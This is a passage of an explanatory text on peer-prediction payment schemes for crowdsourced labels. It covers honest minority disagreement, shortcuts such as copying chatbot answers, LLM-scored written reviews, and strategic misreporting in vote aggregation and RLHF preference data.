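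Later work treats this noise as a separate problem. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue that researchers should judge payments both by how fairly they turn out to reward people and by how well they resist strategic reporting. They call the first property measurement integrity, and they tested peer prediction payments for both properties using simulated participants and real data.

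In a related result, Kong proves that workers' average scores under the determinant payment rank them in the same order as a comparison with the truth would. This holds if each item has a hidden true answer, workers make their errors independently, and at least three of them give informative labels. For the comments, the hidden answer would be whether a comment is mild or harsh, and the best-paid workers would be those whose reactions separate the two most clearly.

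## Workers who disagree honestly

The payment schemes described so far mostly assume that workers are interchangeable. Two workers may disagree about a comment, but each is assumed to have been equally likely to find it offensive, so a worker's answers can be compared with anyone else's. Real crowds contain groups with different standards, and whether a member of a smaller group still earns more by answering honestly depends on how those standards differ.

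Suppose the smaller group is simply stricter. Most workers still take offence at 5% of mild comments and 30% of harsh ones, but members of the smaller group take offence at 60% and 90%. An offended member puts the chance that the comment is harsh at 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.6, and expects a colleague from the larger group to be offended with probability

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

Under the logarithmic payment of Miller and colleagues, with forecasts based on the larger group, "offensive" pays better only if that probability is above about 21%. This worker therefore earns slightly more by answering "not offensive", as most of the larger group would. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which subtracts chance agreement, works better here because strict workers still take offence more often at harsh comments than at mild ones. Their honest labels therefore match a colleague's more often on the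 same comment than on different ones.

That payment fails too if the groups take offence at different things. Suppose half the comments are crude and half are veiled, meaning they express a stereotype about the smaller group in polite words.

| | Offended by a crude comment | Offended by a veiled comment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 30% | 5% |
| Smaller group | 5% | 55% |

Call the difference between the two columns a worker's gap, which is +0.25 in the larger group and −0.50 in the smaller one. An honest worker's average score is then

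½ × (own gap) × (average gap in the crowd).

| Smaller group's share of the crowd | Honest score, larger group | Honest score, smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | −0.044 |
| 20% | 0.013 | −0.025 |
| 30% | 0.003 | −0.006 |
| 40% | −0.006 | 0.013 |

When the smaller group makes up less than a third of the crowd, its members lose points by answering honestly. They would score zero by not reading, and could earn the larger group's score by answering as that group would. Above a third, the smaller group's stronger reactions dominate the average, and honest members of the larger group lose points instead.

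How often real groups are this opposed is an empirical question. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020) expect opinions about whether a headline is offensive to depend on the reader's social community. They also cite evidence that, before the 2016 US election, people were more likely to believe stories that favoured their own candidate. But they think that when there are only two labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment scheme will probably still work despite most reasonable differences between workers.

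### Why no payment works for every crowd

Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs*, proved that no payment scheme can make honesty strictly the best choice for every worker if workers can differ without restriction. Their proof uses workers who are mirror images of each other.

Suppose the larger group takes offence at 30% of crude comments and 5% of veiled ones, while the smaller group takes offence at 70% and 95%. Take an offended worker from the larger group and an unoffended one from the smaller group. Both now put the chance that the comment is crude at 0.857, so both expect the same labels from their colleagues. Any payment calculated from those labels therefore has the same expected value for both workers if they both say "offensive" or both say "not offensive". A payment that makes telling the truth pay more for the offended worker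 also makes lying pay more for the unoffended one. At best, a requester can make both workers indifferent between the two labels, which a flat fee already does.

Agarwal and colleagues say the result applies to payment schemes that collect only labels, when the requester doesn't know how each worker tends to react. Asking for forecasts as well would not help with this pair, because both workers would make the same forecast.

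Workers are less of a problem if they react alike but hold different beliefs about how common offence is. For them, Radanovic and Faltings construct a payment that makes honesty an equilibrium with any number of labels. Instead of a forecast, it uses other workers' labels on items that received the same label as the worker's own. It needs at least twice as many extra items as there are labels, so at least ten for a five-star rating. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for their payment when participants and the experts who make the forecasts start from different beliefs. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if both groups are large and their beliefs come from the same distribution, because a lie tailored to one person's beliefs is no longer profitable.

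When workers react differently, Radanovic and Faltings require only that each worker be consistent, always using the same label for the same opinion. A worker who labels every comment they find offensive "not offensive", and vice versa, would meet this requirement. The requester can use the labels only if it can work out which workers have swapped them.

### Grouping workers by how they label

Agarwal and colleagues try to learn how workers differ from their labels on many items. Their method extends correlated agreement, which rewards pairs of labels that occur together more often than chance, by allowing different pairs to count for different workers:

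1. The requester takes two workers who have labelled many of the same items as a third worker. For each of the two, it builds a table showing which labels go together with the third worker's labels more or less often than chance.
2. If the two tables are nearly the same, the two workers belong in the same group. The requester goes through the crowd in this way, and starts a new group for anyone who fits none of the existing ones.
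3. For each pair of groups, and within each group, the requester estimates an average table and notes which entries are positive.
4. To pay a worker, the requester picks a random colleague and applies correlated agreement, counting a pair of labels as a match if its entry in the table for their two groups is positive.

With the crude and veiled comments, identical labels count as a match within a group, as do opposite labels between groups. If the smaller group is 20% of the crowd, its honest members now average 0.075 points instead of −0.025, and honest members of the larger group average 0.038. Honesty pays for both groups, but more for the smaller one because its members' reactions differ more between the two kinds of comment.

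The method guarantees only that no other plan pays much more than honesty, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result. Any other plan can raise a worker's average score by at most the sum of two errors. The learning error measures how far the estimated group tables are from the true ones, and more labels reduce it. The clustering error measures how badly a group's average table describes its members. To find it, the requester adds up the differences between the table for two workers and the table for their groups, then takes the largest total over all pairs. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error if the number of groups stays the same.

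In an illustration by Agarwal and colleagues, four workers form two groups of two. The entries in the tables for workers from opposite groups are 0.15 or 0.05 in size, while the group average is 0.10. All four entries are therefore off by 0.05, giving a clustering error of 0.2. Honest workers average 0.233 points. The bound is too pessimistic here because nobody gains by misreporting. The payment uses only the signs of the entries, and these are all correct.

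The proof also requires each worker's honest score to exceed the total error, to guarantee that honest work scores higher than labelling without reading. This condition is hard to meet with subjective labels. In the original comment example, honest workers average only 0.031 points, so the errors in a table of four entries would have to total less than 0.031.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the grouping on eight existing sets of labels, each from 10 to 766 workers. The tasks included judging whether websites were suitable for children, whether tweets were positive and whether a bird was a duck. When there were 15% as many groups as workers, imperfect grouping could let a worker gain an average of at most 20% of honest pay by misreporting.

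These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about minorities, because an average over workers can hide a large incentive to misreport in a small group. The researchers sorted the workers using the accepted answers that came with all eight datasets, but a requester with subjective labels has no such answers. Too few workers had labelled the same items for the researchers to measure the learning error, and nobody in the test was paid by the method. For the largest dataset, 15% also means about 115 groups, which requires estimating more than 6,000 tables.

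### What unequal pay does to the workforce

If a requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment without any grouping, and the smaller group makes up 20% of the crowd, it needs a stake of 80 cents per point to cover a cent's worth of reading effort for the larger group. If it also pays everyone 5 cents per comment, then after subtracting that effort, an honest member of the larger group nets 5 cents and an honest member of the smaller group nets 2. A member of the smaller group who wants more can stop reading, imitate the others or find another job.

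If workers in the smaller group leave, the share of "offensive" labels on veiled comments falls. It is 15% when everyone is present and honest, but would be about 11% if half the group left and 5% if all of them did. Each departure also makes honest labeling less profitable for the group's remaining members. After half have gone, the rest lose over 3 cents per comment instead of 2. The requester sees agreement rise and may conclude that quality is improving.

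The evidence on whether honest dissenters quit is indirect. The study of spam filters by Fleisig and colleagues showed that removing workers who disagree can shift the average label, but those workers were removed by the researchers and did not choose to leave. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that payments for effort may disadvantage people with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task. Some designers want certain workers to leave. *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) cites a scheme by Witkowski and colleagues that encourages competent workers to take part and less competent ones to drop out. That makes sense when the task has a correct answer, such as identifying ducks in photographs. For labeling offensive comments, a scheme that uses agreement to measure competence could drive out competent,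 honest workers who hold unusual opinions.

Researchers have proposed several tests of whether such payments are fair. Goel and Faltings use one under which pay may depend only on a worker's own accuracy. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment fails it because an honest worker earns more when the peer is more skilled. *REFORM* (2021) measures unfairness as the gap between what a trustworthy worker earns for a match and what they can expect to earn. If simple agreement pays 10 cents in the original comment example, the gap is 7.4 cents for an offended worker and 1.6 cents for an unoffended one. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulations of peer assessment, existing payments mostly did poorly at rewarding people as their work deserved, and the ones that did best were also very easy to exploit by strategic reporting.

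### Comparing workers with similar peers

A requester could protect minorities by comparing workers only with members of their own group. In the crude and veiled example, honest members of the smaller group would then average 0.125 points, however small their group, and members of the larger group would average 0.031.

This approach requires a lot of data. To have a 95% chance that at least two members of a group see each comment, a requester who assigns comments at random needs 22 labels per comment if the group makes up 20% of the crowd, and 93 if it makes up 5%. Assigning comments by group avoids this, but the requester must first find out which group each worker belongs to. In the example, the difference between two members of opposite groups would reach two standard errors only after they and a third worker had all labelled about 100 of the same comments. If the difference were half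 as large, they would need four times as many comments. The guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues would also no longer apply, because it requires workers to think that every colleague is equally likely to be their peer.

If the requester already knows who is similar, for instance from a social network, one comment can be enough. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes rewarding a worker for matching a friend and penalising them for matching a stranger on the same question. Honesty is an equilibrium if, whatever the worker's opinion, a friend is more likely than a stranger to share it. Both groups in the crude and veiled example meet this condition. The stricter group from the start of this section does not, because an unoffended member expects only 34% of similar workers to be unoffended too, compared with 90% of the larger group, so an honest "not offensive" loses money.

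Chen and colleagues use the same formula for preference comparisons. A worker who prefers answer A to answer B gains if a second worker prefers some answer C to B, and loses if a third prefers C to A, because if A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. In existing data on sushi preferences and on Last.fm, a music service, honest reports would have earned more than misreports. But the comparison version assumes all workers are noisy judges of one shared ranking, so someone with the opposite taste could again earn more by hiding it.

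### Opinions finer than the labels

Even workers with identical standards have more detailed opinions than "offensive" or "not offensive". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, treat an opinion as a number, such as how offensive a comment seems. The requester announces a threshold, and honesty means answering "offensive" whenever the number is above it. Workers near the threshold may have a reason to answer dishonestly, and if enough of them do, the threshold workers actually use moves. An equilibrium is stable if the threshold returns to it after a small move.

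In the main model, a worker's opinion is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the requester pays workers for agreeing with a colleague, and tells them to say "offensive" if their opinion is above a threshold of 0.1. A worker at 0.11 should say "offensive", but sees only a 48.5% chance that a colleague will too, and so says "not offensive". If others near the threshold do the same, the threshold in use might rise to 0.13, then 0.16, until nobody says "offensive". A threshold below zero drifts down until everybody does. A threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the drift.

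Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment prevents this collapse, but the requester can no longer choose the threshold. Suppose the requester wants workers to call only the worst 17.5% of comments offensive. A worker whose opinion of a comment falls exactly on that line expects 29.5% of colleagues to label it offensive. Because that is higher than the 17.5% rate across all comments, "offensive" pays better, both for this comment and for many below the line. If everyone else followed the rule, a worker would earn most by calling 40% of comments offensive. The threshold workers use keeps falling until they call half of all comments offensive, whatever threshold the requester announced.

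Frongillo and colleagues find the same single stable threshold for Kong's determinant payment and for a version of robust BTS, and the robust BTS version reaches it faster. This result depends on opinions having a smooth distribution with one peak. If comments fall into clearly separate clusters and workers judge them with little noise, even paying for simple agreement can produce a stable threshold between two clusters. With three such clusters, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment has two stable thresholds. The original example, with only mild and harsh comments, is an extreme case of this clustering, so the problem does not show up in it.

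The proposed remedy is to ask for more detail and merge the labels afterwards. Workers choose one of four grades, and the requester uses correlated agreement, counting neighbouring grades as matches. In the main model, the stable thresholds are then about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The requester can draw the final line at any of these, and so label about 30%, 50% or 70% of comments offensive. This gives more choice than before, but four grades still can't produce a rate of 17.5%. With three grades and only exact matches counted, workers stop using the middle grade unless their judgements are less noisy. These results all come from calculations and simulations, and real workers may follow an announced rule out of habit or honesty, especially when they would gain little by bending it.

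Some workers may also have more precise opinions than others. Han and colleagues compare experts who can put a probability on rain with people who can say only that it is likely. Coarse labels discard some of what the experts know, but the others would have to guess at probabilities. Han and colleagues therefore let each worker choose the form of answer and design payments under which honesty is an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that the event either happens or doesn't and that everyone knows how reliable each type of worker is, and neither assumption holds for a requester asking about offensive comments.

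## Shared shortcuts, including answers from AI

Peer-based payments reward workers for agreeing, and workers can agree on anything they can all observe. This includes features of the item that they can see without making the judgement asked for, such as an essay's length or its author's name. The guarantees of the multi-task payments assume that no such features exist.

Suppose workers mark essays "good" or "weak". Half the essays are good, and a worker who spends ten minutes reading one judges it correctly 80% of the time. Half the essays are longer than 500 words, which a word counter shows in one second, but length is unrelated to quality. Two workers who read an essay give it the same mark with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while two who call every long essay good and every short one weak always agree. Subtracting chance matches doesn't remove this advantage, because the chance rate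 is 50% in both cases.

| Payment per essay, in points | Everyone reads | Everyone goes by length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.68 | 1 |
| Matches minus chance matches | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.36 | 2 |

If everyone else goes by length, a worker who reads scores zero under the second payment, because that worker's marks are unrelated to anyone else's. Going by length is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays each worker nearly three times as much as they would get if everyone read.

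Reading is also an equilibrium if the stake covers the effort, but the stake must be larger when the shortcut is partly informative. If 70% of good essays and 30% of weak ones are long, a worker among honest readers averages 0.12 points by judging on length and 0.18 by reading. The requester then needs three times the stake, because reading earns only 0.06 points more than the shortcut, compared with 0.18 more if the shortcut were uninformative and averaged zero.

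### Checking a few answers instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved a formal version of this objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. In their model, each worker can obtain two signals about an item. One is a noisy signal of the item's quality and takes effort to obtain. The other takes no effort, is the same for every worker and is unrelated to quality. The requester doesn't know how the signals are distributed and sees only the workers' reports.

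One theorem shows that no payment scheme based on workers' reports alone can guarantee that honesty is their best option. The proof uses a hypothetical signal that takes less effort to obtain than an honest judgement but has the same statistical pattern. Reports based on this signal would look just like honest reports and earn the same, so workers would save effort by using it. For every such payment scheme, there is therefore some situation in which all workers prefer the shortcut, though the theorem doesn't imply that every task is like this.

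The solution is to compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown consider two designs that check a random share *p* of the work. One uses peer prediction for the rest, and the other pays a fixed sum for it. They show that, under conditions most known schemes meet, paying the fixed sum never requires more checks than peer prediction.

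The essay example shows why. Suppose reading an essay takes $1 worth of effort, length is again unrelated to quality, and the evaluator is as accurate as the workers. The requester pays $20 per point for matches minus chance matches, and scores checked essays against the evaluator's marks. A worker who reads the essay then averages $3.60 on a checked essay, while a worker who goes by length averages nothing.

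If unchecked essays earn a fixed sum, reading pays when 3.60*p* > 1, where *p* is the share of essays checked, so the requester has to check at least 28%. Reading is then each worker's best choice whatever the others do. If peer prediction sets the pay for unchecked essays, honest workers net $2.60 at any rate of checking, while workers who all go by length average 10(1 − *p*) dollars. Honesty then pays more only if the requester checks more than 74%. Because the peer bonus pays more for going by length than for reading, a smaller bonus lowers this threshold, to 39% at $2 per point, but never below 28%.

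The general proof requires that the shortcut would be an equilibrium, and would pay at least as well as honesty, if careful work took no effort and there were no checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown verify this for schemes including output agreement, an early peer truth serum, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment scheme, correlated agreement and robust BTS. They assume that the signal used for the shortcut takes each possible value equally often, which workers could arrange by basing it on the items' names. They leave out schemes that need a known prior or an unlimited number of workers, such as the original peer prediction method and the original BTS.

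The comparison makes two other assumptions that matter more. It counts only the number of checks and treats rewards as free, which suits course marks better than wages. It also requires honesty to pay more than every other equilibrium. If the requester accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several, peer prediction needs no checks in the essay example. This weaker requirement may be enough for strangers who label a few items each, but players in the Halloween experiment found profitable equilibria without talking to one another.

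For subjective labels, the trusted evaluator's answer is only another opinion. This does less damage when the scheme subtracts chance matches than when it uses an ordinary pass mark, because subtracting them rewards workers whose reactions rise and fall with the evaluator's, even if they are offended less often. For the mild and harsh comments, a requester who checked one label in ten would need a stake of $3.20 per point to cover reading effort worth one cent. But honest workers who take offence at different things from the evaluator would still lose money.

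Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers so that a few checks can influence every layer. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and peer prediction covers the layers below. Honesty is the only equilibrium because the top layer has to be honest, which gives the next layer a reason to be honest, and so on. The scheme works only if students know which layer they are in.

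### Paying only for what the shortcut leaves out

A requester who knows the shortcut can stop rewarding it. In the essay example, the requester groups the essays by length and calculates the penalty for chance matches only from essays in the same group. Workers who go by length give every essay in a group the same mark, so they match as often across essays as on the same one, and score zero. Workers who read the essays still score 0.18 if length is unrelated to quality. If 70% of good essays and 30% of weak ones are long, they score only 0.15, but their lead over workers who go by length grows from 0.06 to 0.15.

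Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, developed this idea for several layers of effort. They assume that people who do the full work also know what a less careful person would notice. For example, someone who has read an essay properly knows its length and the quality of its grammar. Workers can report these easily noticed features along with their judgement. The requester pays for each layer separately, according to how much the worker's information at that layer reveals about a colleague's report beyond what the layers requiring less effort reveal.

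In their example, evaluators can note an essay's length, check its writing style or judge its quality. A worker who checks only length and style has 0.919 units of mutual information with a colleague's three reports, and judging quality as well raises this only to 0.931. Paying for total information would therefore give workers almost no reason to judge quality. Given the colleague's reports on length and style, a worker who has checked only those two has 0.0041 units of information about the colleague's quality judgement, and one who has also judged quality has 0.0115. The requester can pay a lot for this remaining information about quality and little for information about length and style. In the cheapest solution, the requester pays about 760 times as much for a unit of information about quality as for a unit about style.

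The same approach helps experts who know that most people are wrong. Most people say Florida when asked which American state is closest to Africa. An expert who knows that it is Maine would lose money if paid for agreeing with others. Kong and Schoenebeck would let the expert report both answers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) applies the method to scientific reviewing and warns that reviewers could coordinate on a paper's length or topic.

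The main version of the payment works only for shortcuts the requester has thought of. If the requester removes length, workers could go by the first letter of the author's name instead. Removing the obvious shortcuts still helps, because it is harder for workers to agree on such an arbitrary rule without talking. Kong and Schoenebeck also offer a version that learns the layers from the reports, but it needs many items.

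### Copied answers from chatbots

A chatbot's answer takes seconds to obtain and can be the same for everyone who asks. Workers who copied a chatbot that always answered "not offensive" would earn nothing under the multi-task payments. A chatbot that can tell harsh comments from mild ones is a bigger problem. Suppose it correctly identifies whether a comment is harsh or mild 80% of the time, and labels those it judges harsh "offensive" and the rest "not offensive". The requester has the same chatbot and, in the last column, calculates the penalty only from comments to which the chatbot gave the same label.

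| Worker and colleague | Matches minus chance matches | Penalty from comments with the same AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| One copies, one is honest | 0.075 | 0 |
| Both copy | 0.500 | 0 |

Without the correction, copying the chatbot pays more than twice as much as honesty even when everyone else is honest, because the chatbot's answers track the type of comment better than any one person's reaction does. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The correction reverses this but lowers the honest score by about a third. If the chatbot always got the type right, the correction would reduce the honest score to zero as well, because the method can pay people only for agreement that the AI's answers don't explain, and the type of comment is the only thing linking workers' answers in this example.

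Zhang and colleagues developed this correction for real labels, as an extension of correlated agreement. It has three steps:

1. The requester has an AI model label the items, or a sample of them.
2. The requester groups the items by the AI's label and applies correlated agreement within each group. Both the list of label pairs that count as matches and the penalty for chance matches come only from items in that group.
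3. The requester averages the points in each group and combines the groups according to their size.

Zhang and colleagues prove two results about this score. The stronger one covers every form of cheating, including forming an opinion and then blending it with the chatbot's answer. It shows that honesty scores best, up to a small error, if the workers' chatbot answers add almost no information about the true label or about one another beyond what the requester's AI labels provide. The weaker result covers workers who either answer an item honestly or don't judge it at all. It requires only that, after accounting for the requester's AI labels, people agree with each other more than chatbots agree with each other or with people.

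They tested these conditions on two sets of data. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of AI answers to 10,461 prompts. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled the same items several times. The condition for the stronger result failed, because even two runs of the same model had more in common than a third run could explain. When the requester used the same model as the cheats, the weaker condition failed only for GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, where its runs still agreed with one another more than people did.

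Neither dataset recorded who had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated the original workers as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied an AI model, up to 20% clicked at random and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers and the requester both use GPT-4. An uninformative score would give 0.5.

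| Judgement | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Statistical model of workers' errors | Score corrected for AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Better AI answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The correction improves only slightly on ordinary correlated agreement for the comments, but the gain is large for preference comparisons, where the corrected score also does better in crowds with an unfavourable mix of cheats. In the worst tenth of those trials, correlated agreement reached at most 0.43, which means it tended to rank cheats above honest workers, while the corrected score could still reach 0.77. But when copiers used GPT-3.5 for the preference comparisons, the statistical model did better than the corrected score, reaching 0.96 compared with 0.91.

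AI labels for half the items were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested. But even at 0.85, a cheat outscores an honest worker in about 15% of such pairs, so a low score is weak grounds for dismissing anyone. Real cheats may also be harder to catch than simulated ones, for example if they copy only on the long comments.

### When workers use a different model

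The correction weakens when the requester guesses the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's answers often remained clearly related to people's labels after controlling for another model's answers. In the comment example, suppose the workers' chatbot and the requester's are each right about the type 80% of the time but make their mistakes independently. Two copiers then average 0.435 points, and a copier among honest workers averages 0.048, compared with 0.020 for an honest worker. Real models share many mistakes, so the requester's labels would probably remove more of the copiers' advantage than in this example.

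Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each worker's score separately with each model that workers might be using, and keeping the lowest score. Honest workers should score reasonably well with every model, while copiers should score badly with the one they copied. This method worked better than the alternatives in a simulation where copiers chose at random between two models and the requester had answers from both. The simulation didn't test copying from a model that the requester hadn't considered.

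If every copier used a different model, their answers would agree less and ordinary methods could pick them out. Copying is harder to detect when many workers use the same unexpected model, perhaps because it is new or free. A requester could reduce this risk by adding popular models to its scheme as they appear, but each addition makes it more likely that an honest worker will get a low score. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models tested, and workers can now use much better ones. If a newer model predicts people's opinions more closely, copying becomes more profitable and the requester has less distinctly human agreement to reward.

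### Written judgements

Some requesters want a written opinion, such as a restaurant review or a report on a scientific paper. Counting matches is useless here because two people almost never write the same text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, return to the original peer prediction method and use a language model for the forecast that the requester used to have to calculate. A reviewer's score is

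ln P(colleague's review | reviewer's review),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the colleague's review after reading the reviewer's. A review that identifies a flaw in a proof makes it easier to predict a colleague's complaint about the same flaw.

A vague summary also improves the forecast a little, because it reveals the topic. The second version therefore gives the model a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, along with the reviewer's text, so that repeating the abstract adds nothing to the forecast. Lu and colleagues prove that careful, honest reviewing is an equilibrium, up to a small error, if the model's forecasts are close enough to the true probabilities. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

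They tested both versions on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference held before AI-written reviews were common. GPT-4 first rewrote each review in a standard form so that reviews would not earn points for sharing a writing style. The open model Llama 2 supplied the probabilities. In each of 500 random draws, they replaced one human review with an AI-written one and recalculated the score. The changes in score roughly followed a bell curve, and the shares in the table are calculated as if they did so exactly.

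| AI reviewer | Average drop without the abstract | AI review scores higher | Average drop with the abstract | AI review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 30% | 9.2 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 | 44% | 5.4 | 36% |

All four drops are far too large to be chance, and adding the abstract makes GPT-4's reviews easier to tell from human ones. But more than a third of the time, a GPT-4 review would still score higher than the human review it replaced. A reviewer who handles many papers might notice that careful work pays better, but one who handles three probably wouldn't. Lu and colleagues didn't pay anyone by these scores, and they leave open how well the method would work if reviewers deliberately wrote to suit it.

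Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler method on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. GPT-4 recorded whether each review was positive or negative about each of 19 aspects, such as clarity and novelty, or did not mention it. The requester removed whatever a review shared with the requester's own AI-written review, then compared the rest with another reviewer's review. This identified simulated copiers better than comparing the reviews directly.

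### A classifier as the reference

The requester can also compare a worker's label with the prediction of a program trained on everyone else's labels. In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2017) train a classifier to predict an item's label from features such as the words in a comment, so most items need only one worker. The requester gives a small sample to two workers and uses their rate of agreement and the overall share of each label to estimate how often workers make mistakes. The requester then adjusts the training for those mistakes and pays each worker according to how well their label fits the classifier's prediction. In a simpler version, the worker earns a fixed bonus for matching the prediction.

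This can help workers who honestly report a minority view. In the comment example, an offended worker expects only 26% of colleagues to agree, but thinks there is an 86% chance that the comment is harsh. If the classifier reliably labels harsh comments "offensive", the worker's best choice is to answer "offensive" too.

Under both payments, honesty is an equilibrium only if workers' labels are informative, the classifier does better than chance, and each opinion makes the matching prediction more likely than not. Liu and Chen state only the first two conditions. If only 10% of comments were harsh, an offended worker would put the chance of a harsh one at 40% and earn more by answering "not offensive". The requester must also know the true share of each label in advance, and the two shares must differ. Liu and Chen did not test the method on people.

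The classifier offers little protection against shortcuts, because it can learn them. If workers mark essays by length, it will predict marks from length, and a worker who reads carefully will appear to make mistakes. The known shares provide a partial check. If 60% of essays are good but workers all call only the longest 50% good, their perfect agreement is inconsistent with the known share, and the requester can pay everyone the minimum. But Liu and Chen assume that workers also know the share, so workers could call the longest 60% good and pass the check.

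## Workers who want to influence the result

Peer-based payment schemes are designed for workers who care only about their pay. A worker who also cares about the result, for example because they want a comment's author banned or want to change what an AI model tells people about abortion, weighs the pay lost by misreporting against the chance of changing that result.

In the example of mild and harsh comments, the peer truth serum needed a stake of 9.2 cents per point to make reading the comments worthwhile. At that stake, an unoffended worker who falsely reports "offensive" loses about 1.2 cents on average. If the worker believes this label has a one-in-fifty chance of getting the author banned, and values the ban at more than 60 cents, they gain more by lying than by being honest, leaving aside any discomfort at lying. To deter someone who values the ban at $60, the requester would have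 to raise the stake a hundredfold, and an honest label would cost about $10 instead of 10 cents. The requester would have to offer this to everyone, because it can't tell who has an outside stake. No fixed bonus is large enough for every worker, since another may value the ban at $6,000.

### Averages and medians

The requester can combine the labels in a way that makes lying useless, instead of paying more for honesty. Suppose five people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Four give it 3, 4, 4 and 5. The fifth believes it deserves 7 and wants the result to be as close to 7 as possible.

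| Fifth rater's report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | 4.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 4 |

If a requester averages five ratings, a rater who wants a higher result can raise the average by exaggerating. If the requester instead uses the median, the middle of the five ratings, a rater who is already above it can't raise it this way. That rater can change the median only by reporting a rating below it, which would lower it.

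Dietrich and List (2026) prove this in general in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, and illustrate the median with an example from Francis Galton. In 1907, the statistician reported that about 800 visitors to an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median, but could have distorted the average badly. But the median ignores how much people differ, so in the table it would be 4 whether the fifth rater believed 5 or 10.

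A rule is strategyproof if nobody can bring the result closer to what they want by misreporting. The median has this property only when people want the result to match their honest opinion. Suppose four people rate a restaurant 3, 4, 5 and 6. A fifth thinks it deserves a 4 but wants it to score high because the owner is a friend. Reporting 10 instead of 4 raises the median from 4 to 5. The unoffended worker who wants an author banned also has a reason to misreport, because "offensive" is that worker's best answer even under a majority vote. Strategyproof rules are therefore better suited to questions about what a model should do than to questions about what a worker perceives.

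They also run into trouble when questions are linked. Suppose a comment breaks a platform's rule exactly when it is both insulting and aimed at a particular person:

| | Insulting? | Aimed at a person? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. The requester could take votes on only the first two questions and work out the third from the results, in which case the comment breaks the rule. But then worker 2, who thinks it doesn't, can reverse the verdict by falsely answering that the comment is not insulting. Dietrich and List prove that, for three or more questions linked in this way, any method of combining answers will sometimes reward a lie if it accepts every consistent set of answers, always gives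 a consistent result, treats workers equally and favours neither side in a two-way split.

### Lying to train a model

Developers who train AI models on preference comparisons usually fit a score to each answer and then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a worker prefers it to another.

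Suppose five workers compare every pair among answers A, B and C, and an answer earns a point each time a worker prefers it. Three workers like A best, then B, then C. The other two like B best, then A, then C. If all are honest, A earns 8 points, B earns 7 and C earns none. The two who like B best can make it win by each lying about one pair that doesn't include B. If they claim to prefer C to A, A falls to 6 points and B still has 7.

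Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study workers who care about how the finished model behaves. In their theory, every answer has a known list of features, such as length or humour, and each worker gives every feature a weight. A worker's satisfaction with an answer is the amount of each feature multiplied by its weight, added up over all the features. Honest workers usually choose the answer they like better, but sometimes choose the other one, especially when they like the two almost equally. A strategic worker invents a false set of weights and labels every pair as someone with those weights would. The developer wants the model that gives workers the highest average satisfaction.

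In the simplest example, worker 1 cares only about the first feature and worker 2 only about the second. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1's real satisfaction | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worker 2's real satisfaction | 0.50 | 0 |
| Real total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Worker 1's satisfaction according to a false report | 0 | 0.75 |
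| Total with the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both workers are honest, the developer trains the model to give answer A. If worker 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the developer chooses answer B, and worker 1's satisfaction rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A similar lie also succeeds under a method designed to protect the least satisfied worker.

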